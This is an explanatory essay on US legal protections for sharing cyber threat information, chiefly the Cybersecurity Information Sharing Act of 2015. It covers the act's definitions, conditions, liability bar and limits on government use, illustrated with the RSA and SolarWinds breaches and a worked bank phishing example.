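# Legal safe harbors for sharing cyber threat information, and what AI developers would need

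## Why would a company need legal protection to share news of an attack?

Organizations share cyber threat information when they tell one another, or a government, about attacks on computer systems and ways to stop them. A company that does this may breach privacy or competition law, create evidence for people who want to sue it, or alert a regulator to its own failings. Some laws reduce these risks through safe harbors, rules that shield conduct from specified liability if it meets stated conditions. The main such law in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which covers voluntary sharing among companies and with the federal government.

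The act's original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The current extension lasts until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The act does not specifically address artificial intelligence (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*), so AI developers have to work out how far rules written for computer intrusions apply to their own incidents.

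### What a victim can tell others

In March 2011 attackers broke into RSA, a US security company owned by EMC. RSA's SecurID tokens helped other organizations check who was logging in to their networks. According to a later reconstruction by the Finnish security firm F-Secure, an email with the subject "2011 Recruitment plan" was sent to one EMC employee on March 3 and copied to three others. It was forged to look like it came from a recruiting website. The attached spreadsheet contained an object in Flash, Adobe's multimedia format, that exploited a vulnerability that had no patch yet. The exploit installed a backdoor called Poison Ivy, which connected to the attackers' server and gave them control of the machine and every network drive its user could open. From there they reached the SecurID data.

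Almost every part of that account is useful to another company. A network operator can use the server's address to block connections and search old logs for earlier ones. The spreadsheet's fingerprint, a 32-character string computed from its contents, lets a scanner recognize any exact copy. Staff who have seen the wording of the email are less likely to open the next one, and administrators can use the vulnerability's name to identify which software to patch or switch off. Customers can learn from a description of the damage whether they can still trust their tokens.

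US law calls such items cyber threat indicators, meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system. A defensive measure is a technique, signature or device that detects or blocks the threat. CISA 2015 protects sharing either one only for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability.

RSA disclosed the attack on March 17, contacted thousands of customers and worked with federal agencies and several industry sharing centers, its executive chairman told the House Intelligence Committee (Coviello, 2011). An RSA blog post described the phishing emails and the spreadsheet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA hackers exploited Adobe Flash vulnerability*. But antivirus researchers could not find the file. Someone, most likely an EMC employee, had uploaded the email to a shared scanning service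 on March 19, where it sat among tens of millions of samples until an F-Secure analyst found it five months later. With the fingerprint of the uploaded message, researchers could have looked it up at once.

A warning mostly benefits people other than the sender. F-Secure believed that the attackers were targeting the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and that they used the SecurID data stolen from RSA to break into both. Coviello testified that RSA knew of only one later attack involving the stolen data, and that it failed. On either account, RSA's customers most needed the warning.

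The gap between those who gain and those who take the risk was even wider in 2020, when FireEye, another security firm, announced that a foreign state had breached its network, though no law required it to do so. According to testimony in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), FireEye assigned almost 100 people to the investigation and traced the intrusion to an implant hidden in an update of SolarWinds network software, which more than 17,000 companies had downloaded. The government's own defenses had missed it. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, wondered whether the country would still be unaware of the intrusion if FireEye had not disclosed it.

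A warning about an attack is what economists call a public good, because one company's use of it takes nothing from another's and a company can benefit without contributing. In the testimony *Cybersecurity Information Sharing and the Freedom of Information Act*, former Homeland Security official Rosenzweig (2012) applied this idea to threat information and listed what a sender could lose, including reputation, market value and money in lawsuits. Since the sender gains little directly, even a modest legal risk can keep it from sharing.

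### The legal risks, one at a time

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, published in March 2015, listed the legal risks of sharing news of an attack before CISA 2015. Those risks matter again whenever the act lapses, as it did for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

Collecting the information can itself be an offense. The federal Wiretap Act forbids anyone to intercept the contents of electronic communications in transit, and violators face criminal penalties and civil damages. Read literally, this covers a scanner that searches the body of incoming email for signs of an attack. One exception applies if a party to the communication consents, but courts are reluctant to infer consent, and in 2015 eight states generally required consent from both sides, which would include the attacker. Another exception lets a provider intercept or disclose what it must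 to protect its own rights or property. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has read this exception as excluding the property of third parties. A firm could therefore probably scan its own traffic to protect itself, but it had a weaker legal basis for passing the contents along in real time to protect somebody else.

The Stored Communications Act bars companies that offer email, messaging or remote storage to the public from divulging the contents of stored messages, and from giving a government records about a customer. An employer that runs email only for its own staff falls outside this rule, so it could probably share the text of a message like the one that reached EMC. A public email provider that found the same message in a customer's mailbox could not be as sure that sharing the text was legal. It could probably tell another company the IP address the message came from,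 because an address is not content. Telling a government agency was legally riskier, because the address might count as a customer record. The Justice Department maintained that the characteristics of a virus and aggregate traffic patterns are not customer records, but some lawyers read the statute more broadly. Another federal statute, on devices that capture addressing data, posed little legal risk because it has a wide exception for protecting a network and does not prohibit disclosure.

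Separate privacy statutes cover cable operators, banks, health providers and telephone carriers, and none of these statutes had an exception for cybersecurity. If a cable company shared threat data that included a subscriber's name, the subscriber might be able to sue. State privacy laws, often stricter than the federal ones, raised many more legal questions for companies that operated nationally.

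Sharing information about attacks could also help customers sue a company for negligence after a breach. Those customers must show, among other things, that the company should have foreseen the attack. A company that has described an earlier attack to a sharing group has left a record of what it knew, and one that received such a description and did nothing would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The law therefore gives some companies a reason to avoid learning about attacks. The Congressional Research Service still thought the danger fairly small, because customers often cannot prove an actual loss and because a doctrine of tort law generally bars recovery of purely financial harm. The same records could also help shareholders sue a company's directors, as Target's shareholders did after its 2013 breach.

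A contract can forbid a company from sharing information even when the law allows it. Security firms usually learn of an attack because a client has hired them, and they would typically need that client's consent before sharing anything, as Mandia (2021) explained in his written answers to the Senate committee, *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc*. A breached company may also face claims that it broke a promise to keep data safe, and what it told others can help to prove when it knew of the breach.

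Sharing news of an attack with a competitor can create antitrust risk. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. Courts would judge most exchanges of threat data under the rule of reason, which weighs how much an arrangement harms competition against how much it helps. Technical details of an attack rarely reveal anything about prices, but as of 2015 no court had squarely decided a case about sharing them.

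A company that shares information can also lose rights that depend on secrecy. Lawyers often direct the investigation of a breach so that attorney–client privilege will keep the findings out of court, and giving those findings to an outsider may waive the privilege. Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Two companies can deal with these risks by contract, but that was harder with the government because the Department of Homeland Security's standard sharing agreement reportedly contained wording that could forfeit intellectual property rights. Gregory Garcia, the department's former assistant secretary for cybersecurity, said that it gave some companies "a lot of heartburn".

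Once a federal agency holds a document, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A 2002 statute exempted information about critical infrastructure, meaning systems vital to the country, but only if a company sent it through a particular office with the right certifications. FOIA's general exemption for confidential commercial information covered some of the other material. Rosenzweig considered this protection inadequate because a 2011 Supreme Court case had shown that even a long-settled reading of an exemption can change.

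The Congressional Research Service judged that regulators were perhaps the main concern for companies considering sharing information with the government. In 2010 a cyber-intelligence company told the government that billing information for nearly 9,000 patients of LabMD, a Georgia medical laboratory, was accessible on a file-sharing network, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the tip to open an investigation of LabMD. The case confirmed that shared information can start an enforcement action, but it is imperfect evidence that companies are punished for reporting their own problems, since LabMD had not sent the information itself. Public companies also feared that a frank report to one agency could show the Securities and Exchange Commission that they had told investors too little.

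### Five legal tools

Lawmakers and agencies have five tools for reducing these risks, and each leaves something uncovered.

- An authorization declares conduct lawful even where another statute might forbid it. CISA 2015 authorizes companies to monitor their systems and to share indicators, which deals with the wiretap problem. An authorization alone does not stop anyone from filing a suit and making the company defend itself.
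- A bar on lawsuits, also called liability protection, blocks suits over the act of monitoring or sharing. It does not cover the harm done by the incident itself, so a customer whose data the attackers took can still sue over poor security.
- An exemption takes conduct or information outside one particular law. An antitrust exemption states that specified conduct between competitors does not violate antitrust law, and a disclosure exemption keeps information given to a government out of public-records requests.
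- A use restriction limits what a government may do with information it receives. The 2002 statute on critical infrastructure, for instance, bars the use of material submitted in good faith in civil actions.
- Agency guidance explains how an agency reads the law and when it expects to enforce it. It binds no court.

In April 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidance saying that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014), an analysis by the law firm Venable, noted that the guidance offered no safe harbor to a company that shared in good faith but accidentally disclosed something commercially sensitive. The agencies also could not stop a private competitor from suing.

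### From sector centers to a statute

Federal policy at first focused on organizing companies to share information and left the law mostly unchanged. In 1998 a directive from President Clinton called for information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), nonprofit bodies through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. That October, Congress tried legal protection for a single problem, the fear that computers would misread the year 2000, by passing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The act limited the use in court of companies' statements about the bug and gave them a temporary antitrust exemption for working together on it. The 2002 statute followed, with its disclosure exemption and use restriction for critical infrastructure.

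Pressure for broader protection grew after attacks like the one on RSA. Coviello asked Congress for a safe harbor in October 2011. The next month, House Intelligence Committee chairman Mike Rogers introduced the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act. Security Magazine's *Cyber Security Bill Promotes Data Sharing* (2011) reported that the bill would shield companies from lawsuits and public disclosure. The committee published endorsements from executives, including Coviello. The bill passed the House in two successive Congresses but never became law, and neither did rival Senate bills. Civil liberties groups objected that it would send too much personal information to the government, and the Obama administration, which wanted its own version of a sharing law, twice threatened a veto. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency then made technology companies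 warier of being seen to share anything with the government. Congress enacted CISA 2015 in December 2015 as the first title of a larger cybersecurity act.

### Was sharing already lawful?

Many of the people who did the sharing thought the new law unnecessary. In April 2015, Granick published a letter from security experts in *Technologists oppose CISA/information sharing bills* (2015). They argued that the information they needed generally contains no private data, so privacy law seldom prevents sharing. The signatories, of whom there were 65 according to IT Security Guru's *65 security researchers call for rejection of US cyber bills* (2015), wrote, "We do not need new legal authorities." Rosenzweig, who supported legislation, conceded much of this. He called the uncertainty "rather overblown" and attributed much of the hesitation to lawyers' caution. He added that complaints about ambiguity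 were partly a way of asking for immunity.

He still saw a need for a statute because the existing exceptions allowed a provider to make tailored disclosures to protect its network, but effective defense might require routine ones, and the line between the two was unclear. A company's lawyer might advise against sharing even without expecting a suit to succeed, since defending a weak suit costs money and the company loses little by staying silent. In a survey of more than 700 information technology security practitioners, which the Congressional Research Service cited, half gave potential liability as the main reason for not joining a sharing initiative. The survey measured what practitioners believed, so it cannot show how many would have shared if the law had been clearer.

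The sceptics have the stronger argument for material like RSA's: a file fingerprint, a server address and an email sent to the company's own staff. Their argument is weaker for public email and cloud providers, which see the most attacks and hold other people's messages. When CISA 2015 lapsed in 2025, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* advised companies that sharing was still permissible but riskier, and that they should do it with a lawyer's guidance. A legal review may take too long for a warning that is useful for only a few hours.

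Legal risk is only part of why companies hesitate to share. By 2021 the act had been in force for five years, but Mandia reported that organizations were still reluctant because they feared lawsuits, the media, their shareholders and their customers.

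## What sharing does the US law of 2015 protect, and on what conditions?

CISA 2015 protects a company for sharing information only if the company meets every condition in the act. The information must count as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, and the company must share it for a cybersecurity purpose. The company must also remove certain personal information, keep the material secure and respect any limits its source set. A company that fails to meet a condition loses the act's protections and has to rely on the older laws and their exceptions, but it has not committed an offense under the act.

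Much of the practical detail comes from *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), which Congress ordered the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to write. The guidance does not have the force of law, and a court could read the act differently.

### Threats, indicators and defensive measures

The act's other definitions depend on the term "cybersecurity threat". In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), it means an action that takes place on or through an information system and could lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The term excludes authorized actions and actions that the First Amendment protects. For example, a customer who uses a lot of bandwidth with permission is not a threat, even if the service slows for everyone else.

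The definition also leaves out any action that "solely involves" a violation of consumer terms of service or a consumer licensing agreement. Joining a social network under a false name, against its rules, is not by itself a cybersecurity threat. If the same person uses the account to send malware, the exclusion no longer applies. Many terms of service forbid hacking, so without the word "solely" the exclusion could have left many real attacks outside the act.

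A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. It counts even if nobody has exploited it, so a software publisher can warn others about a flaw in its own product before an attack.

To count as a cyber threat indicator, information must be "necessary to describe or identify" at least one of these things:

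- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a network for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, including unusual activity that appears to indicate one
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- malicious command and control, meaning a way of operating someone else's system remotely without permission
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attackers took
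- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law prohibits disclosing it

The last item is less useful than the others because a company relying on it must first check that no other law forbids disclosing the information. The act makes this legal review unnecessary for the earlier items. For example, a company that shares an attack method can ignore conflicting statutes, as explained below. A careful lawyer will therefore try to fit the information into one of the earlier items.

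The word "necessary" excludes most of what a company knows about its customers and its business, but the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice read it as allowing some context. In their view, a company may describe a system's normal behavior if others need that to recognize the abnormal behavior. It may also report when the intruders got in, how they moved through the network, which types of files they opened and what the repairs cost. It may sometimes name another victim. For example, a security firm that finds malicious code in a supplier's product can identify the supplier, because customers could not otherwise tell whether they were at risk.

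The definition of a defensive measure covers actions, devices, procedures, signatures and techniques that address a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A firewall rule that blocks a type of malicious traffic qualifies. The definition excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to a system whose owner has not consented. A program that broke into the attackers' server to delete stolen files would therefore be excluded. Congress explained when it passed the act that it was not authorizing companies to "hack back".

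The law protects sharing a cyber threat indicator only if the company shares it for a cybersecurity purpose. To judge this, the two departments suggest looking at who receives the information and whether they can use it to protect a system. Giving a list of a ransomware gang's latest victims to an agency that can alert them probably qualifies, while posting the list publicly is less likely to.

### Permission to monitor, defend and share

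Section 1503 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, gives private companies three permissions. A company may monitor its own systems, and those of anyone who agrees in writing, for a cybersecurity purpose. It may operate defensive measures on the same systems to protect the owner's rights or property. It may also share indicators and defensive measures with other companies and with federal, state and local governments, or receive them from any of these.

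The permissions to monitor, defend and share each apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a company that stays within the act can do these things even if another statute forbids them. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice read the phrase as overriding conflicting federal law, both civil and criminal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) likewise described it as applying to all three activities. A separate provision overrides state and local laws that restrict the same activities, including, in the departments' view, state privacy laws.

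The phrase largely removes the wiretap problem. "Monitor" means to acquire, identify, scan or possess information that a system stores, processes or carries, so it covers scanning incoming email for signs of an attack. When the act lapsed in 2025, the law firm Wiley warned companies in *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* that they could no longer rely on this permission and would again have to consider the Wiretap Act and the federal statute on capturing addressing data.

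The monitoring permission is also wider than the Wiretap Act's exception for providers, which concerns a provider's protection of its own rights and property, because a cybersecurity purpose can be the protection of anybody's system. Shortly after the act passed, the surveillance-law scholar Orin Kerr concluded that it let a provider monitor its network and the traffic on it for cybersecurity purposes, or have a third party do so (reported in emptywheel, *Legal Analysis of OmniCISA Reinforces Cause for Concern*, 2015). Kerr was somewhat tentative about the wording but thought that the act expanded operators' powers "in significant ways" (quoted in Durusau, *Coal in your stocking*, 2015). Granick, who had published the security experts' letter against the sharing bills, also objected to the monitoring permission. She warned that it would create a category of monitoring by internet providers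 that federal regulators could not control, whatever its effect on people's privacy.

Only a "private entity" may use the act's permissions for monitoring and defending. That term covers individuals, companies and nonprofits, and the U.S. Code extends it to state, tribal and local governments when they run utilities. Other state and local bodies may share indicators but do not get the act's protection from lawsuits. Foreign companies can take part, but foreign governments cannot. A US company may still warn a foreign government if other law allows it, but the act does not cover that sharing.

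### What the sender must do first

Anyone who monitors a system, operates a defensive measure, or sends or receives an indicator under the act must use a security control to keep outsiders from accessing the indicators and defensive measures. The act sets no minimum strength for this control.

A company that receives an indicator must also obey any lawful restriction that the source placed on it. If an industry sharing center sends out a malicious address for members only, a member that forwards it to an outsider is not sharing in accordance with the act. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice treat every transmission as a separate act of sharing, so each company in a chain must meet the conditions itself.

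Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information not directly related to a cybersecurity threat that it "knows at the time of sharing" concerns a particular person or reveals who someone is. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by running a technical tool configured to remove such information. Personal information directly related to the threat can stay, even if the company knows whose it is.

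In a phishing email, the sender's address, the subject line, the text, the malicious link and any infected attachment typically count as indicators, even if some of them identify a person. A company usually has to remove the recipients' names. It can often replace them with a category such as "senior management", but it may keep a name if others need it to recognize the next attack. The departments also list types of information that are unlikely to relate directly to a threat, including medical records, personnel files, purchase histories, school transcripts and bank statements.

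The removal duty refers only to indicators, but the departments advise companies to clean defensive measures the same way, since a rule for blocking phishing emails, for example, may contain an indicator.

### Does the knowledge standard let too much through?

Privacy groups criticized the bill before it passed. The Brennan Center's *Why Surveillance Won’t Prevent Cyber Attacks* (2015) argued that it "drives a hole through existing privacy laws" and would let the government obtain people's personal information without their knowledge or consent. Whether that is fair depends heavily on the law's phrase "knows at the time of sharing".

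The standard is more lenient than many privacy rules, which apply to any information that someone could link to an individual, such as an account number. Under CISA 2015, a company can leave an account number in the data it shares if it does not know whose number it is. The standard is also awkward to apply when removal is automated. A cleaning tool removes what it was designed to find, and if a customer's name turns up in an unexpected field, nobody at the company may know it is there. A company that examines its data closely will know of more personal information, and so have more to remove, than one that relies on a crude filter.

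Supporters of the standard can answer that the act still requires a company to conduct a review or use a tool. They can also point out that the definition of an indicator covers only necessary information, which is typically technical data with no names in it. Under a stricter test based on what a company should have noticed, a plaintiff could argue in every case that the company had not looked hard enough, and lawyers would want to check each warning before it went out.

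The definition of an indicator excludes the worst cases. The two departments warn that the entire contents of a compromised computer's hard drive are unlikely to qualify, and that the same limit applies to network logs sent in bulk. But a single log entry that qualifies can still contain unrelated personal information, such as a name, which is why the removal duty exists.

The act is weaker on enforcement. It gives individuals no right to sue a company that shares too much. They would have to find another law that the company had broken and persuade a court that the act did not apply. They would also have to find out about the sharing, and the act does not require a company to tell them. The Brennan Center's phrase overstates what a company may deliberately send, but the critics were right that a person whose details are wrongly shared has little chance of a remedy.

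Homeland Security's automated sharing system helps protect privacy by accepting information only in standard fields, which leave less room for stray personal details than a free-form email.

### The bar on lawsuits

Section 1505 bars certain lawsuits, which the permissions alone do not. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), nobody can maintain a suit against a private entity for monitoring a system, or for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure, if the entity did so in accordance with the act. A court must "promptly" dismiss such a suit, but how promptly may depend on the dispute. If a customer alleges that a company knew the file it shared contained a name, a judge may need evidence of what the company's staff knew before deciding whether the bar applies.

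The act permits companies to operate defensive measures, but the bar on lawsuits in section 1505 does not cover this activity. If a company's new filter wrongly cuts off a customer and the customer sues, the company can argue that the act authorized the filter, but it cannot use the bar to get the case dismissed.

The bar also does not protect what a company does with a warning. The Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, argued that companies may delay responding to threat intelligence for fear that a wrong decision will lead to expensive litigation after an attack. The act creates no duty to act on a warning, but it does not cancel duties under ordinary negligence law, and section 1505 does not keep a warning out of evidence. The 2002 critical infrastructure statute offers some help because it limits the use of submissions in civil suits. A company can rely on both laws for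 the same information if it meets the requirements of each.

When a company shares information with the federal government, the bar generally applies only if the information goes through a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. In practice, the company sends it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (the cybersecurity agency), which accepts indicators by email, web form or automated feed. The company does not have to use any special wording. The U.S. Code allows two exceptions to the channel requirement. A company may discuss a previously shared indicator with any federal agency to describe the threat or develop a defense. A regulated company may also communicate with its federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat.

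For a private company that meets all the other conditions, the results are as follows.

| Recipient | Does the act override conflicting laws? | Does it bar lawsuits over the sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Another company or an industry sharing center | Yes | Yes |
| The cybersecurity agency, through its email, web form or automated feed | Yes | Yes |
| The company's own federal regulator, about a cybersecurity threat | Yes | Yes |
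| The FBI, to discuss an indicator already sent to the cybersecurity agency | Yes | Yes |
| The FBI, as the first federal recipient | Yes | No |
| A foreign government | No | No |

The order of the messages therefore matters. If a company emails an indicator to the FBI first, the bar does not cover that email, even if the FBI passes it to Homeland Security at once. If the company had written to the cybersecurity agency first and then talked to the FBI, the bar could have covered both communications. Even then, it would cover only the indicators and defensive measures discussed with the FBI, not anything else an executive mentioned.

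Sharing directly with the FBI carries less legal risk than the table may suggest. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice say that sharing threat information with law enforcement generally raises no liability issues, particularly when a company is reporting a crime. The act still allows such sharing, and the company keeps the act's other protections, including its limits on public disclosure and on use by regulators.

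The president may designate a second agency to run a similar channel, but not the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency. The Department of Defense still receives indicators, because Homeland Security's channel must automatically pass them on to it and other federal departments.

A company that shares information through an industry center keeps its protection even if the center then forwards that information to the government improperly. In that case, the center loses its own protection.

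No court appears to have applied the bar, though this is based on web searches, and a case-law database might contain a ruling. The lack of rulings could mean that the bar discourages weak suits or that hardly anyone has wanted to sue over shared indicators. Companies therefore have no judicial guidance on how strictly to read "necessary" or "directly related", and they depend on the two departments' interpretation.

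### What the act leaves in place

For many companies, the most important of section 1507's limits on the act concerns contracts. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the act does not amend or supersede a contract or a terms of service agreement. A security firm that promised to keep a client's information confidential still needs the client's consent to share it, even though the act would override a statute that imposed the same secrecy. A company may also have to keep its promises to its own customers about their data.

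It is unclear how the contract provision affects the lawsuit bar, which protects a company against any "cause of action" over its sharing. A company that broke a confidentiality agreement with a client could argue that the contract survives but that the court must dismiss the client's suit. The client would have the better argument, because section 1507 applies to the whole act, including the bar, and a contract that nobody can enforce has in effect been superseded. Until a court decides this, a company would be unwise to rely on the bar against a business partner.

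The act also leaves trade secret and other intellectual property rights in force, so sharing a warning does not entitle a company to disclose a supplier's secret source code. Companies must still meet any duty to report incidents to the government, and sending indicators through the automated system does not normally satisfy it, since regulators want more detail than the system's fields can hold. The act exempts threat sharing from antitrust law, but it does not permit price-fixing or boycotts.

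Sharing is voluntary. The act does not allow a federal agency to demand information from a company, to withhold its own indicators from companies that send none, or to make a grant or contract depend on a company's participation. It also creates no liability for choosing not to share. If the act expires, its protections still cover sharing that took place while it was in force.

### A worked example

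Suppose attackers email the staff of a small bank a link to a copy of the bank's login page. An employee types in a password and a one-time code. The attackers enter both on the real page before the code expires, then look through several customers' accounts. The bank wants to send three things to a rival bank and to the government: the address the email came from; that day's server log, which includes customers' names; and a description of how the trick worked.

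The sender's address is an indicator because it helps to identify the attempt to deceive a user. The bank can include it even if it belongs to a real person whose mailbox the attackers hijacked. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice discuss a similar case where attackers send phishing emails from an employee's account at a large corporation. Other companies could not feasibly block everything from that corporation, so they need the exact address. The bank should remove the names of its own staff who received the email, unless others need them to spot further attacks. It may then send the address to the rival and to the cybersecurity agency, and the permission to share and the bar on lawsuits apply in both cases.

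The full log does not qualify because most of it records ordinary customers using their accounts, which is not needed to understand the attack, and the bank knows that the log contains names. If the bank sends it anyway, the act does not protect sharing it with either the rival or the government. The disclosure might still be lawful, depending on financial privacy law and what the bank had promised its customers.

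The bank can solve most of this problem by extracting the entries that the attackers created. The attackers' IP address, their login times and the kinds of pages they opened describe the threat, and the bank can delete the customers' names. It keeps its protection if a name gets through without its knowledge, as long as it reviewed the extract or ran a suitable filter. The lawsuit bar is also most useful for these entries, since hardly anyone would sue over a phisher's address but a customer might well sue over a leaked name.

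The attack method fits two parts of the definition because it defeats a security control and tricks a legitimate user. The bank can share it with both recipients, along with any context they need to recognize the trick. If the bank adds a rule for detecting fake login pages, the rule is a defensive measure and gets the same protection. But if an outside security firm had worked out the method and its contract with the bank forbade disclosure, the bank would need the firm's permission.

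The bank should also send the three items in separate emails. A company that fails to remove personal information as the act requires loses the act's protections for that sharing, and the departments count each transmission as one act of sharing. If all three items went in one email, a plaintiff could argue that including the log removed protection from the address and the method too. The act does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

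When sharing with the government, the bank should write to the cybersecurity agency or its own federal regulator before it contacts the FBI. If it calls the FBI first, it may still share the address, the cleaned log entries and the method, but the law's bar on lawsuits does not cover that call.

The rival bank must keep the material secure and follow any restriction the sender attached, such as a ban on passing it further. If it tells the first bank's customers about the break-in to win their business, the act will not protect it, because selling a product is not a cybersecurity purpose. The first bank is still protected for its original warning.

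## Once the government has the information, who may see it and use it?

If the bank in the example above emails the attackers' IP address to the cybersecurity agency, officials in many other parts of the government may soon have it too. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence receive such information automatically, and other agencies may also receive it. Every two years, inspectors general review how the government has carried out the act, and the intelligence agencies' watchdog office, IC OIG, compiles the results. Its *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) states that 18 federal agencies connected directly to Homeland Security's automated system in 2024. Companies that take part in the system can also receive indicators from it.

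Recipients may not learn who sent an indicator. In the first review, IC OIG's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2017), the Energy Department reported that the system had hidden the sending company's name, so every indicator seemed to come from Homeland Security. The Justice Department also did not know who had sent its indicators.

Because so many people may see an indicator, the act protects the sender mainly by limiting how they can use it. The main limits, in section 1504(d) of title 6 of the U.S. Code, apply to indicators and defensive measures that a company shares under the act, whichever federal agency receives them first.

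### Public records, privilege and private contacts

An indicator or defensive measure that a company gives the federal government is exempt from FOIA and from state and local public-records laws. FOIA usually lets an agency release exempt material, but CISA 2015 requires officials to withhold this material "without discretion". Because the exemption is written into CISA 2015 itself, it also addresses Rosenzweig's worry that courts might narrow FOIA's general exemptions.

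The exemption covers only indicators and defensive measures. If the bank's email also complained about a software supplier, somebody could request that passage, and the agency would need a different reason to withhold it.

A company may designate an indicator as its own commercial, financial and proprietary information, and the government must then treat it that way. This eases the fear that sharing would forfeit intellectual property rights. The disclosure exemption applies automatically, but the company has to make the designation itself or authorize someone in writing to do so.

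Sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive any privilege or trade-secret protection that applies to it. A company whose lawyers are directing a breach investigation can therefore send the government an attack method without giving opponents in court grounds to argue that it has waived the privilege. The protection does not create a privilege where none existed, and it does not cover the rest of the lawyers' findings if the company sends those too. It also does not cover sharing with a rival or a state government, where the company would need to rely on a contract or ordinary privilege law.

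A 2021 case shows why the last limit matters. A federal judge ordered the law firm Clark Hill to give a former client a consultant's report on a hack that had exposed the client's data. The firm argued that the consultant had written the report for litigation. But the firm had shared it with its leadership, IT staff and the FBI, and the judge took this as evidence that the report had other uses. CISA 2015 would not have settled the dispute, because the judge was deciding whether the report was privileged at all.

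The trade-secret protection may also be weaker in practice than in law. If the government sends a security firm's detection rule to everyone on the automated system, the firm keeps its legal rights, but its competitors may have a copy of the rule.

The act also exempts indicators from rules on *ex parte* communications, which are private contacts with an official who is deciding a matter. These rules often require the official to put the contact on the public record so that other parties can respond. For example, a telephone company with a license application before a regulator might discover that its network is under attack. Without the exemption, it might have to choose between warning the regulator's staff and keeping the attack off the public record.

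### What officials may use it for

Federal officials may disclose, keep and use shared indicators and defensive measures "solely" for these purposes:

- a cybersecurity purpose
- identifying a cybersecurity threat, its source or a security vulnerability
- preventing or responding to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction
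- preventing, investigating or prosecuting a serious threat to a minor, including sexual exploitation
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from the threats of death or harm listed above, or crimes under particular federal laws on fraud and identity theft, espionage and trade secrets

The act prohibits every other use. The FBI may use the bank's log entries to find and prosecute the people who broke into the accounts, because computer intrusion comes under the listed fraud laws. A tax inspector may not search the same entries for undeclared income. But some of the permitted purposes are broad. For instance, the act does not define "serious economic harm", and the harm need not be related to computers.

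State and local governments may use indicators for the same purposes, and their copies are also exempt from public-records laws. However, the provision covering them lacks the express ban on other uses that binds federal agencies.

The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security also had to write privacy guidelines that limit how long agencies keep indicators and require agencies to destroy personal information they know is unrelated to a permitted use. Officials who knowingly and willfully break the act's rules face sanctions. If an agency learns that it has shared a US person's information in violation of the act, it must tell that person. But the act does not give anyone a right to sue the government for misusing an indicator.

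### Was it a surveillance law?

One of the main objections to the bill in 2015 was to its list of permitted uses. Senator Ron Wyden, who cast the only vote against it in the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that a sharing bill without adequate privacy protections was "a surveillance bill by another name".

The objection depended on the combined effect of several parts of the act. Investigators normally need a warrant, a court order or a subpoena to get the contents of a person's email or the records of an account. The act lets a provider hand over such material voluntarily if it qualifies as an indicator. The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) may then receive it, and investigators may use it in cases unrelated to the attack. Information that a company shared to stop an intrusion could therefore help prosecute one of its customers for leaking secrets, even though no judge had approved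 its collection.

The bill's sponsors, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, replied that no company had to share anything and that the government could not demand indicators under the act. They also pointed to the narrow definition of an indicator and the duty to remove personal information. Before the Senate passed the bill, they dropped a provision that would have let the government use indicators to investigate serious violent felonies. But Congress later loosened another limit by changing the Senate version's "imminent" threat of death or serious harm to a "specific" threat.

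The critics were right that the act lets investigators use shared information to pursue other crimes listed in it. The sponsors' safeguards reduce the amount of personal information that reaches the government, but they do not prevent that use. It is harder to establish how often investigators have used the information this way.

The inspectors general have reported almost no harm to privacy. For the 2017 review, which covered 2016, they mostly collected agencies' answers to a questionnaire. None of the ten agencies and military bodies that answered said it had received personal information unrelated to a threat, or had sent or received a notice that someone had failed to remove such information. Nine of them answered for all the ways they shared information, but the NSA answered only for Homeland Security's official channels because it believed the act covered nothing else.

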